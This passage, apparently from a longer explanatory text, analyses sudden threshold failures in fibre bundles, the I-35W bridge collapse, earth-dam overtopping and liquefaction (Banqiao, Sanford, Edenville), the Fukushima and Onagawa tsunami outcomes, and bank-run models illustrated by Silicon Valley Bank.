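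Under a load of 30 newtons, each fibre starts with 3, so the two weakest snap. The other eight now carry 3.75 each and the third snaps, and then the fourth. The remaining six carry exactly 5 newtons each, which the weakest of them can just bear, and the damage stops. One more newton changes the result completely:

| Load | Fibres left after each round of breaking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 newtons | 8, 7, 6 | The bundle holds |
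| 31 newtons | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 0 | Every fibre breaks |

The strengths of the ten fibres add up to 55 newtons, but the bundle can hold only 30 because the fibres do not reach their limits at the same time.

A very large bundle behaves in the same way. *Statistical Physics of Fracture and Earthquake* treats fibres whose strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let σ be the load divided by the original number of fibres, and U the fraction that survives. Each survivor carries σ/U, and the fraction of fibres strong enough for that is 1 − σ/U. The damage stops when U = 1 − σ/U, which gives

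U = ½ + √(¼ − σ)

At σ = 0.24, 60 per cent of the fibres survive. At 0.2499, 51 per cent do, and at 0.25, half do. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution and every fibre breaks. The surviving fraction therefore falls more and more steeply, without limit, as σ approaches 0.25, and then jumps from a half to zero. The unlimited steepness and the jump each violate the Lipschitz condition.

A bundle close to its critical load gives some warning, because the number of rounds of breaking it goes through before it settles grows without limit as the load approaches that value. Real structures often share load less evenly. *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles* (2008) points out that the positions of the breaks matter if only the nearest fibres take over the load of a broken one. A cluster of breaks then puts extra strain on the fibres around it.

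### The I-35W bridge, 2007

The I-35W bridge carried eight lanes of traffic across the Mississippi in Minneapolis. At about 6:05 p.m. on 1 August 2007, during resurfacing work, 139 metres of its main span fell 33 metres into the river. The collapse killed 13 people and injured 145.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) traced the failure to the bridge's gusset plates, the flat steel plates that joined the beams of the truss holding up the road. The plates at the joints that failed were half an inch (13 mm) thick and should have been about twice that. The design firm had used the right method elsewhere on the bridge but apparently never did the full calculation for these plates, and neither state nor federal reviewers noticed.

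Computer models showed that when the bridge opened in 1967, its own weight already stressed parts of the plates beyond their yield point. The surrounding steel had not yielded, and it held those parts in place for 40 years while the load grew. The table shows the load on the diagonal beam where the collapse began, as a fraction of the load the designers had planned for.

| Stage | Fraction of design load |
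|---|---|
| Original bridge, without traffic | 0.77 |
| Thicker road deck, 1977 | 0.90 |
| Heavier barriers, 1998 | 0.95 |
| Day of the collapse: some concrete removed, traffic present | 0.93 |
| Same day, with construction materials and vehicles | 1.05 |

The contractor had put sand, gravel and vehicles close together above the weak joints. They added about 3 per cent to the bridge's weight but accounted for about 11 per cent of the load in the diagonal. The sand and gravel weighed less than the concrete that workers had already removed from the road, so anyone comparing only those weights would have judged the bridge no worse off than before the resurfacing.

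The upper end of the diagonal then shifted sideways, and past a certain point it kept moving without more load. The plates tore, and the load moved to the matching joint on the other side of the bridge, which failed in the same way. The truss had no other way to carry its load to the ground, so the failure of one main part was enough to bring it down.

A small flaw also contributed to the failure, as in a shell. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show the plates bowed along one edge, by 11 to 25 mm where investigators could measure the bowing. In the models, bowed plates failed at a lower load than flat ones. An inspection engineer had reportedly seen the bowing but believed it dated from construction, and investigators found no sign that anyone had analysed it.

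### What safety factors protect against

Engineers stay away from thresholds by leaving a margin. The rules for the I-35W bridge limited the stress in each part to 55 per cent of the yield stress, a safety factor of about 1.8. A correctly designed plate could have withstood several ordinary errors together. If the load is 20 per cent higher than planned, the steel 10 per cent weaker and the plate 10 per cent thinner, the stress relative to the steel's strength rises by a factor of 1.2/(0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.5, which is still below 1.8. Some steel samples from the bridge's beams were weaker than specified, but federal engineers judged this to be normal variation that the design rules allowed for.

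The error in the gusset plates exceeded the safety margin. The plates were half as thick as they should have been, and the load in the diagonal was 5 per cent above its design value, so the stress was about 2.1 times what it would have been in a correctly sized plate under the design load. This calculation is rough, because a plate does not collapse as soon as it starts to yield. A larger safety factor would have covered this mistake, but an error can be any size when nobody does the calculation.

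Engineers later rated the bridge's strength in connection with the 1977 and 1998 work, but the standard method also left out the gusset plates. After the collapse, the NTSB asked the state to analyse the construction load as it might have if the contractor had requested permission. That analysis, which again omitted the plates, indicated that the bridge could carry the load. Inspectors examined the bridge more often than the rules required, but they were looking for deterioration, not design errors.

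Deterioration can also use up a structure's safety margin without anyone noticing. In 1996, gusset plates failed on a bridge over the Grand River in Ohio. They had corroded all the way through in places, and the rust had hidden how much steel was missing.

A safety factor applied to each part separately is a poor guide to what happens once a part fails. Suppose two identical rods share a weight, each loaded to 55 per cent of its strength. If a hidden crack breaks one, the other has to carry 110 per cent of its strength and breaks too. If three rods each started at 55 per cent, losing one would leave the other two at about 83 per cent, and they would hold. Protection against progressive collapse therefore depends on spare routes for the load as well as on the strength of each part.

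The reliability of a factor for shells depends on the tests behind it. Spacecraft designers have used NASA's factors successfully for decades, including on the Space Shuttle. But the recommendation for unstiffened cylinders whose stiffness differs by direction, as in many composites, is based on tests of only twelve specimens. The guide also recommends caution for cylinders longer than five times their radius, because no tests have checked the formula for cylinders of those proportions.

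Safety factors work well when engineers know roughly where the threshold is and the remaining errors are smaller than the margin. Engineers need a separate check to find larger errors. Ten of the 14 state transport departments that the NTSB surveyed had approved bridge designs that later turned out to be deficient. Minnesota now requires a second firm to review every major bridge that a consultant designs.

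## Dam overtopping and the cliff-edge effect

An earth dam's visible margin against floods is its freeboard, the height of the crest above the water. Overtopping begins when the freeboard reaches zero. The U.S. Bureau of Reclamation's *Flood Overtopping Failure of Dams and Levees* (2019) cites a 1985 survey that attributed 35 per cent of earth-dam failures to overtopping. It also reports that some dams and levees have survived a few inches to more than a foot of water flowing over them, while others failed quickly, so zero freeboard does not reliably mark the point of failure.

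### From the first overflow to a breach

Let h be the depth of the water above the crest, in metres. The flow over each metre of a broad, flat crest, in cubic metres per second, is about

q = 1.7 h^(3/2)

The flow over a dam's crest is proportional to h^(3/2), where h is the depth of water above the crest, because the stream's depth grows in proportion to h and its speed in proportion to the square root of h. A depth of 1 cm sends 1.7 litres a second over each metre of crest, 10 cm sends 54 litres and 30 cm sends 280. The slope of the flow curve is zero at h = 0, so the overflow starts without a jump or a kink.

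The water speeds up as it runs down the far side of the dam, and it drags at the soil. Engineers call the drag on each unit of area the shear stress, τ (tau). The Bureau of Reclamation's *Erosion of Rock and Soil* gives the rate of erosion as

ε = k(τ − τc)

where τc is the critical stress needed to start erosion and k measures how easily the soil comes loose. Below τc, nothing erodes. Above it, the rate climbs in a straight line, so this curve has a kink but no jump either.

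USACE (2017), from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, describes how the overtopping water wears away the downstream face until a headcut forms, a step in the soil with water falling over it. The headcut then retreats towards the lake, cutting through the crest. The outflow stays small during this stage because the lakeside edge of the crest is still intact and limits the flow. If the overflow stops in time, the dam can survive.

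Once the headcut breaks through the lakeside edge, the crest gets lower. If the water flowing over the crest was 10 cm deep and the crest drops by 10 cm, the depth doubles and the flow almost triples. The stronger flow erodes the soil faster, which lowers the crest further. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, nobody can save the dam after this point.

### Where the jump comes from

A simplified model isolates the feedback. Suppose the lake is so large that its level stays constant, and the water wears down the crest directly, without a headcut. Erosion begins only when the water over the crest is more than 10 cm deep. The crest then sinks at a rate of 2(h − 0.10) metres per hour, and each centimetre it sinks makes the water a centimetre deeper. If the starting depth is h₀, the depth after t hours is

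h = 0.10 + (h₀ − 0.10)e^(2t)

so the excess over 10 cm grows about 7.4-fold every hour.

| Starting depth | Crest lowered after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 cm | 0.6 cm | 5.4 cm | 40 cm |
| 11.0 cm | 6.4 cm | 54 cm | 4 m |

For a flood of fixed length, the damage is a Lipschitz function of the starting depth, with a constant of about 6.4 after one hour and about 400 after three. If the lake stays high indefinitely, no constant is large enough. A dam with a starting depth of exactly 10 cm stands forever, but one that starts at 10.1 cm eventually washes away because the tiny excess multiplies repeatedly, as in a chain reaction. The first trickle over the crest does not grow this way and is harmless in this model.

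The overtopping depth needed to destroy the dam also depends on how long the flood lasts. If the dam is lost once its crest has sunk by a metre, the initial depth needed is about 10.2 cm for a three-hour flood and about 26 cm for a one-hour flood.

The soil matters even more, because the Bureau's values for k differ by a factor of about 10,000 between the most erodible soils and the most resistant ones. If the soil in the model were 100 times more resistant, the excess depth would take about 35 hours to double, and most floods would end before the dam lost much height. When Hurricane Katrina sent water over the levees of New Orleans in 2005, those made of highly erodible soil breached, while those of medium or low erodibility did not. A dense, even cover of grass also protects a dam well until the water strips it off.

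Resistant soil also reduces the damage if a breach opens. *Scoping research to improve dam and levee breach prediction* notes that the peak flow from a breach in well-compacted clay may be only 1 per cent of that from loose silt or sand. Concrete dams on sound rock can withstand much more overtopping. In 1964, a flood poured over Gibson Dam in Montana for 20 hours, at depths of up to about a metre, and did little damage.

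For a first assessment, the Bureau nevertheless recommends assuming that any overtopping breaches an earth dam. It suggests drawing a fragility curve, which shows how the probability of failure changes with the load, only if this cautious assumption makes the risk look unacceptable or if a more precise answer could change the conclusion.

### Banqiao, 1975

Banqiao Dam was an earth dam about 24 metres high in Henan, China. Its builders designed it for a storm of 530 mm of rain in three days. After engineers repaired and raised it in the 1950s, people called it the "Iron Dam".

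In August 1975, the remains of Typhoon Nina stalled over the region. According to San José State University, about a metre of rain fell in three days, and rainfall on the first day exceeded the previous record by 40 per cent. Silt kept the dam's gates from releasing water at their full rate, and flooding cut the telephone lines.

Late on 7 August, the lake began to flow over the crest. Workers formed a human chain and tried to repair the embankment as it eroded. The water over the crest reached a depth of about 0.3 metres before the dam gave way at around one in the morning. A wave more than 9 metres deep swept through the villages downstream at nearly 50 kilometres an hour, and the reservoir emptied in about six hours. Shimantan Dam, on a nearby river, had collapsed half an hour earlier with 0.4 metres of water above its crest.

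Sixty-two dams failed in the region. Without telephones, the operators could not warn people downstream in time to evacuate. China's official death toll is 26,000. Eight senior Chinese officials estimated 230,000, including many who died later from hunger and disease.

### Sanford, 2020

On the evening of 19 May 2020, floodwater from Edenville Dam in Michigan reached Sanford Dam downstream, less than two hours after Edenville collapsed. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what happened at both dams.

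Sanford Dam had a fuse plug, a section of embankment designed to wash away in a large flood and release water before it could damage the rest of the embankment. The top of the fuse plug was 0.6 metres lower than the lowest point of the main embankment.

| Time | Event at Sanford Dam |
|---|---|
| 7:19 p.m. | Water starts to flow over the fuse plug |
| 7:46 p.m. | Water starts to flow over the main embankment |
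| About 8:20 p.m. | The main embankment begins to breach |

The main embankment therefore lasted about 34 minutes after the first overflow. The fuse plug's crest held for at least 27 minutes. It was wide, with a gentle downstream slope and a cover of vegetation, and passing vehicles may have compacted it. These features would help an ordinary dam survive, but here they delayed the release of water. France and colleagues think a faster washout would have made no real difference, because the flood far exceeded what Sanford's two spillways could carry.

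No one died or suffered a serious injury at either dam, because local authorities had started moving people out the night before.

### Edenville's hidden threshold

Edenville Dam collapsed without eroding from above. France and colleagues conclude that the most plausible cause was static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in loose, waterlogged sand. As the load on such sand increases, its grains start to slip into a tighter packing. If the water between them cannot escape quickly enough, its pressure rises and pushes the grains apart, and the sand loses most of its strength. In laboratory tests, loose sand from the dam reached its greatest strength after a small deformation and then weakened sharply. A thin shell also loses strength once it starts to buckle, though the physics is different.

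The lake had been rising for a day and a half after heavy rain. By the afternoon of 19 May it was about 1.7 metres above its normal level and 0.9 metres above the previous record, set in 1929. Engineers and operators worried that waves would erode the lakeside slope and that water would come over the top. They considered cutting a controlled breach at a low part of the dam, but put off the decision because the lake's rise had slowed to about 2.5 to 4 cm an hour. At that rate, the water would have taken at least eight hours to reach the original height of the crest.

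At about 5:35 p.m., with the lake still 0.3 to 0.45 metres below that height, the downstream side of a 12-to-24-metre stretch of the dam slid away in less than ten seconds. The thin wall of soil left on the lakeside held for another 10 to 20 seconds. A local resident filmed the whole collapse.

The film is the main evidence against overtopping, which would have left signs of erosion on the downstream face. The film shows none before the slide. It also shows soil moving at about 5 metres per second, close to the 4.8 that the investigators calculated for sand that had suddenly lost its strength. A slow leak that carried soil out of the dam would probably have produced muddy water or visible holes, but witnesses reported neither.

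The investigators don't know exactly what triggered the liquefaction. Part of the crest had also sunk by at least several inches about half an hour before the collapse, so a little water seems to have crossed this low spot in the final seconds or minutes, but not enough to explain the failure.

The record lake level almost certainly contributed to the collapse by adding to the load and forcing more water into the sand. But it was a mistake to judge the danger by the distance between the water and the crest. The investigators calculated that even at the lake's normal level, the slope had only slightly more strength than it needed to avoid this kind of collapse. Water-pressure sensors inside the embankment would have been more relevant, provided engineers knew about the loose sand and how little extra pressure it could take.

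Drilling at the dam had repeatedly found loose sand, but until engineers looked at old construction photographs in 2005, they believed the builders had compacted the soil. Owners and consultants had analysed the stability of only two cross-sections in more than 1.8 kilometres of embankment, neither in the part that failed. Regulators concentrated on whether the spillways could carry an extreme flood without water overtopping the dam.

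Opening the gates further would have lowered the lake by about 0.3 metres, and France and colleagues can't say whether that would have prevented the collapse. A flatter slope or a supporting bank of earth probably would have prevented it. The owners could have afforded either, and had already done similar work on other parts of the dam.

The evacuation succeeded because the county's emergency manager acted on her unease about the dam operator's reports instead of waiting for a threshold. She ordered people to leave while volunteer firefighters were available overnight. One reading of the official emergency plan would have delayed the evacuation until the dam failed.

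### The cliff-edge effect

Nuclear engineers call this kind of danger a "cliff edge effect". The IAEA safety glossary (2022) defines it as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in a parameter abruptly moves a plant from one state to another.

The definition gives no number for "small" or "abrupt", so it covers a steep but finite rise as well as a true jump. It also describes only what happens to the plant, not how probable that is.

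### Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the east coast of Japan sent a tsunami towards two nuclear plants built at different heights.

| | Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1 to 4 | Onagawa |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the ground above sea level | 10 m | 14.8 m, lowered to about 13.8 m by the earthquake |
| Height the water reached | About 14 to 15 m | About 13 m |
| Result | Three reactors melted down | All three reactors shut down safely |

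At Fukushima Daiichi, much of the emergency electrical equipment was in basements. The tsunami flooded generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes power around the plant. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators could still deliver electricity. Some of the others stayed dry, but the switchgear connecting them to the reactors was flooded. Without power, the operators could not keep the fuel cool, and more than 150,000 people eventually left their homes.

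A 9-metre wave would still have wrecked the seawater pumps, which stood on lower ground by the shore. But the switchgear and the air-cooled generators would have stayed dry, giving operators a much better chance of keeping the reactors cool. The plant had several flood thresholds, and the one at ground level was the worst because so many safety systems failed together once the water passed it.

The one working generator belonged to reactor 6, which stood with reactor 5 on ground 3 metres higher. Operators used it to cool both reactors. This comparison suggests that the higher ground and dry generator helped, but it can't isolate their effect, because both reactors had already been shut down for maintenance and their fuel was giving off less heat.

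Onagawa's ground was only about 0.8 metres above the tsunami. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen the site's height when it expected a tsunami of about 3 metres. The plant was also fortunate that one of its five outside power lines survived the earthquake. Despite the height of the ground, seawater got into the basement of reactor 2 through an underground opening and disabled two of that reactor's three emergency generators.

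In 2008, staff and consultants for TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers considered the figure too speculative to act on at once and asked for more study.

### How stress tests looked for cliff edges

After the accident, European regulators asked every nuclear operator in the European Union to find out how far its plants were from a cliff edge. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. The common instructions came from the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), whose two examples of a cliff edge were floodwater rising over a protective dike and batteries running out during a power cut.

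The operators started with the earthquake or flood that each plant was designed to survive, then considered increasingly severe ones. At each stage they asked which equipment would fail and whether the rest could still cool the fuel. They looked for the level at which serious fuel damage became unavoidable, and for changes that would raise that level.

The second part of the test varied time instead of water level or shaking. Operators assumed that the plant lost its outside power, then its emergency generators, then its remaining supplies, however unlikely each loss was, and worked out how many hours staff would have before the fuel overheated. If the batteries last eight hours and a mobile generator takes nine to arrive, the plant has a cliff edge at eight hours. A bigger battery or a closer generator removes it.

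Japan ran similar tests. Kansai Electric reported that reactor 3 at its Ohi plant could withstand shaking 1.8 times as strong as the design earthquake, and a tsunami of 11.4 metres, four times the design height of 2.85 metres. A figure like this is more informative than a statement that the plant meets its design standard, because it identifies what fails first. But it covers only the quantities the operator varied. A test that modelled higher lake levels at Edenville and checked only for overtopping would have shown a comfortable margin on the afternoon the dam collapsed.

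The international reviewers of the European tests found that countries had measured their safety margins in different ways, and asked for common guidance. They recommended that plants be able to withstand natural hazards expected no more than once in 10,000 years and, for earthquakes, a ground acceleration of at least a tenth of gravity. These were minimum levels for the hazard itself. The tests set no single safety margin for all plants, so each regulator decided how far beyond those levels the cliff edge had to be.

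International rules for new nuclear designs also require an "adequate" margin against cliff-edge effects, without fixing a percentage. The engineering firm SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists such margins among the lessons of Fukushima that the IAEA turned into requirements. A percentage would have been hard to choose because the margin has to cover the error in the hazard estimate, and that error can be very large. Before the accident, TEPCO estimated that the largest tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi would reach 6.1 metres. The ground around the first four reactors was more than 60 per cent higher than this estimate, and the water still rose 4 or 5 metres above the ground.

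## Bank runs and thresholds set by expectations

A bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, even if its loans would have repaid all of them. The threshold in a bank run is an amount of withdrawals. Unlike the water level behind a dam, withdrawals depend on people's expectations, because each depositor decides whether to withdraw partly by guessing what the others will do.

### A solvent bank that cannot pay everyone at once

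Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but a bank cannot quickly sell its loans at a good price. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, traces runs to this mismatch.

Suppose a bank owes 1 to each of 100 depositors. It has 20 in cash and loans that will repay 90 if it keeps them. It is solvent, because its assets are worth 10 more than its debts. But if it has to sell loans early, buyers will pay only 70 per cent of their face value.

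Let w be the amount that depositors withdraw. The first 20 comes out of cash. To raise the rest, the bank must sell loans with a face value of (w − 20)/0.7. It still owes 100 − w to the depositors who stay, and it can pay them in full if the remaining loans cover that:

90 − (w − 20)/0.7 ≥ 100 − w

This holds as long as w is at most 43.3. To raise 1, the bank must sell loans worth 1.43, so it loses 0.43. Its spare 10 can absorb the losses from raising about 23.3 this way, in addition to the 20 it has in cash.

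| Withdrawals | Loans left | Owed to those who stay | Share they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 80 | All |
| 40 | 61.4 | 60 | All |
| 43.3 | 56.7 | 56.7 | All, with nothing to spare |
| 50 | 47.1 | 50 | 94% |
| 60 | 32.9 | 40 | 82% |
| 80 | 4.3 | 20 | 21% |

The share in the last column never jumps. It has a kink at 43.3 and then falls by at most about 8 percentage points for each extra 1 withdrawn, so it is a Lipschitz function of withdrawals. The abrupt change comes from the depositors' decisions. Someone who expects 40 withdrawals can leave the money in and collect the interest, while someone who expects 60 should withdraw before the others. If everyone expects a run, everyone tries to withdraw, but the bank can raise only 83 in total, so 17 depositors get nothing.

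The threshold also rises and falls with the price of the loans. At 80 per cent of face value it would be 60, and at 60 per cent it would be 35. Above about 89 per cent, the bank could pay all 100 depositors at once, so none of them would need to worry about whether the others withdrew. If other banks sell similar loans in a wider panic and push the price down, the threshold can fall even at a bank that has done nothing differently.

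### Two equilibria

The standard theory of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). At the first of the model's three dates, each depositor puts in 1, which the bank invests. The investment returns R, which is more than 1, if the bank holds it until the third date, but only the original 1 if the bank interrupts it at the second. On that second date, a fraction t of depositors discover that they need their money immediately, while the others can wait. Only the depositors know which group they are in, so the bank cannot refuse people who withdraw out of fear.

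The bank promises r to anyone who withdraws halfway, where r is a little more than 1. This is a form of insurance against needing the money early, and it is the reason people use the bank instead of investing on their own. The bank pays people in the order they arrive until it runs out. If a fraction f withdraw, each of those who wait receives

R(1 − rf)/(1 − f)

or nothing if the bank has already run out.

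Suppose R = 2, r = 1.1 and t = 0.25. If only the quarter who need their money withdraw, those who wait get about 1.93 each, which is more than 1.1, so waiting is better. If more than about 82 per cent withdraw, those who wait get less than 1.1. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank runs out after paying 91 per cent of them, and anyone who waited gets nothing, so withdrawing is better.

Both patterns are equilibria, meaning no depositor can do better by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. The run is worse for everyone. Depositors receive 1 on average, which they could have had safely without a bank, and the bank has to break off investments that would have doubled their money. In this model, the run equilibrium disappears at r = 1, but the bank then offers nothing that people couldn't get by investing directly.

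Almost anything could tip depositors from one equilibrium to the other. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. One bank can therefore fail while another with identical accounts survives. The model also gives no probability for each equilibrium, so there is no risk curve whose slope anyone could measure. This is a more basic problem for the assumption that risk varies smoothly than a steep curve would be.

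### How private information produces a single threshold

In *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) made the investment risky, so it now pays R with a probability that rises with θ, the state of the economy. Depositors also no longer know θ exactly. Each privately sees its value with a small error, anywhere between −ε and +ε. Economists call games with this kind of private noise global games.

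At very low θ, a depositor should withdraw even if nobody else panics. A depositor whose signal is just above that range should run too, because roughly half of the other depositors have seen a worse signal and many of them are certain to run. Depositors with slightly better signals then have a reason to run as well, and the chain continues upwards until the investment looks good enough to outweigh the fear of other people's withdrawals. A similar chain works down from very high θ, where no patient depositor would withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which patient depositors run if their signal is below a critical value θ* and stay if it is above.

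The usual argument for global games requires every extra runner to increase the incentive to run. In a bank, that stops being true once the money is gone, because further runners only lengthen the queue. The paper's proof gets around this but relies on the errors being spread evenly between −ε and +ε.

These runs are still panics. Over much of the range below θ*, depositors would be better off if they all stayed, and they run only because they expect others to. A depositor whose signal is exactly θ* has no idea how it ranks among everyone's signals, and so regards any share of patient depositors running, from none to all, as equally likely. With tiny errors and depositors who care only about the average payout (a simplification, since the original model includes risk aversion), the numbers from the previous example give these critical values:

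| Promised early payment r | Chance of success below which withdrawing is right even if nobody panics | Chance of success below which depositors run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

At r = 1.10, a run occurs even when the investment has a 75 per cent chance of doubling depositors' money. Goldstein and Pauzner prove in general that offering more to depositors who withdraw early raises the threshold. In a later model of the same type, from *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, the threshold depends on the bank's balance sheet and profitability as well as the deposit contract, so a bank's managers can move it without meaning to.

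The noise determines how steep the transition is. If θ is more than ε below θ*, every patient depositor sees a signal below the threshold and runs. If θ is more than ε above θ*, none do. In between, the share who run is

½ + (θ* − θ)/(2ε)

which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a band of width 2ε. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/(2ε).

Suppose θ* is 0.5. With ε = 0.05, 60 per cent of patient depositors run when θ is 0.49 and 40 per cent when it is 0.51. With ε = 0.005, all of them run at 0.49 and none at 0.51. Better information has made the transition ten times steeper. This is an awkward result, because at a dam or a reactor better measurements help operators to keep their distance from the threshold and leave the hazard itself unchanged. Here, more accurate information in the hands of depositors changes the hazard. At ε = 0, when everyone knows θ and knows that everyone else knows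 it, the curve does not become a clean step. Both equilibria return over the middle of the range, and θ no longer settles which of them occurs. (The prediction of a cutoff is for rational investors, though some of the AI investors that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, tested on a similar game also settled near it.)

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients raised money and deposited it. The bank put much of this money into long-term government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. Rates then rose from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December, and the market value of the bonds fell.

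On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, said the same day that it would close. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of SVB's $166 billion in deposits and nearly three times its capital. The bank ended that day with a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to the California regulator's order (Fortune, 2023). Customers had requested another $100 billion for 10 March, but the regulator closed the bank that morning.

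The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41 per cent at other large banks. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account, and a start-up's payroll money can easily exceed that.

Like the bank in the example, SVB would have been repaid the face value of its bonds if it could have held them to maturity. But it is harder to call SVB sound, because bonds bought when rates were low pay less than the market rate for years. The bank would have survived only if depositors had left their money there at low interest in the meantime. The inspector general blames poor management of interest-rate risk and a badly communicated plan to raise capital. These problems help explain why SVB suffered a run, but weak assets alone don't explain why a quarter of the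 deposits left on one particular Thursday.

In November 2021, supervisors criticised SVB's plan for finding emergency funds and the way it divided its deposits into types, according to a list of open problems published by the Federal Reserve. But they did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, and the inspector general found that they should have looked more closely at how rising rates affected the bonds. Both the supervisors and the bank's managers seem to have assumed that loyal customers would stay.

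The usual indicators looked fine. SVB's main capital ratio was 12 per cent, two percentage points above the average for large banks. Accounting rules let the bank value bonds it intended to hold to maturity at what it had paid for them, so the fall in their price did not reduce their value on its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve lists the ratings of 24 stock analysts on 1 March, and 23 of them recommended buying or holding the shares. A better warning was that investors betting against the shares had been increasing their positions since April 2022. Like Edenville Dam, SVB had a comfortable margin in one quantity but very little in another.

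Other banks provide a rough test of the two theories. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payments data to identify 22 banks that suffered runs that month. These banks tended to have weak balance sheets, which fits a threshold in fundamentals. But many banks with similarly weak balance sheets had no run, and the banks that did have runs were disproportionately publicly traded, so everyone could see their share prices fall. That looks more like depositors coordinating on a public signal. This evidence is not decisive, because different banks can have different thresholds and the data may miss some weaknesses that depositors knew about.

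### Whether social media made runs faster

The Federal Reserve concluded that social media appeared to have fuelled the run on SVB, along with a close network of investors and firms that withdrew together. The chairman of the House Financial Services Committee called it the first bank run fuelled by Twitter. Rose (2023), in *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*, set it beside earlier runs:

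| Bank | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate, 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly 7 days or less |
| SVB, 2023 | 6% | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature, 2023 | 10% | 20%, with 9% more due the next day | 1 day |
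| First Republic, 2023 | 32% | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

The recent runs were clearly faster, but Rose doubts that the technology for moving money explains much of the difference. Large companies could already withdraw electronically by the late 1970s, and in 1984 staff in Continental's wire room watched the withdrawal orders come in while the lobby stayed calm. Smartphones may have saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two. Rose finds the depositors more unusual than the technology. SVB's shared the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to leave, whereas Continental's came from many industries. Signature's run consisted of only about 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million. A few hundred finance directors who know one another can empty a bank without social media, although Rose accepts that SVB's customers used it and their phones to coordinate.

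Two statistical studies find that social media matters. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports that banks with high exposure to Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run on SVB. Among banks with the usual weaknesses, higher exposure also went with larger deposit outflows that quarter. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) covers the calmer years from 2009 to 2022. Non-core deposits, which are mainly large fixed-term deposits and money placed through brokers, responded to weak profits 74 per cent more strongly at the third of banks that Twitter users discussed most than at the third they discussed least. Core deposits, such as ordinary current accounts, showed no such difference.

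Banks that attract attention may differ in other ways, so Gam and colleagues also used an event that no bank controlled, Twitter's doubling of the permitted tweet length in November 2017. After the change, users tweeted more about banks they had rarely discussed before, and those banks' non-core deposits became more sensitive to profits. The effect also appeared at banks whose finances were already easy to follow, which suggests that Twitter does more than spread news about profits and may also show depositors that other depositors are watching.

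Both studies measure how strongly deposits or share prices react, but not how quickly depositors withdraw. Cookson and colleagues track share prices by the hour but deposits only by the quarter, and Gam and colleagues measure deposit changes over half a year. Together they provide good evidence that online attention makes banks more fragile. The evidence that it shortened runs from ten days to one is weaker, and the concentration of depositors seems to explain that change at least as well.

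### What insurance and central bank lending do to the threshold

Deposit insurance can keep withdrawals below the threshold. Suppose the government insures 60 of the 100 deposits in the first example, and their owners stay because they trust the guarantee. At most 40 depositors can then leave, and the bank can pay them and still repay everyone else, so the uninsured depositors have no reason to run either. If 94 of the deposits were uninsured, as at SVB, withdrawals could go well past the threshold of 43. The average for large banks is 41, just below the threshold, though real banks have different balance sheets from the one in the example.

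In the simplest version of Diamond and Dybvig's model, where the bank knows how many people will need their money early, insurance removes the run equilibrium at no cost. People who believe the promise don't run, so the government never has to pay. A bank could also announce that it will stop paying out after a certain number of withdrawals. With the numbers used earlier (R = 2, r = 1.1 and t = 0.25), any limit between 25 and 82 per cent of deposits would reassure those who can wait. But if the number who need money varies unpredictably, a limit that stops a panic will sometimes leave people without money they need, a problem that insurance avoids.

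Account-level evidence mostly agrees. The FDIC (2026), which insures US deposits, studied daily transactions at SVB, Signature and First Republic and found that insured households generally stayed, while the largest uninsured depositors were the most likely to leave. Martin, Puri and Ufier found that insurance reduced withdrawals at a bank in distress, but that as the bank approached failure, it raised its interest rates and new insured deposits largely replaced the uninsured money that was leaving. Insured depositors had little reason to care what the bank did with their money.

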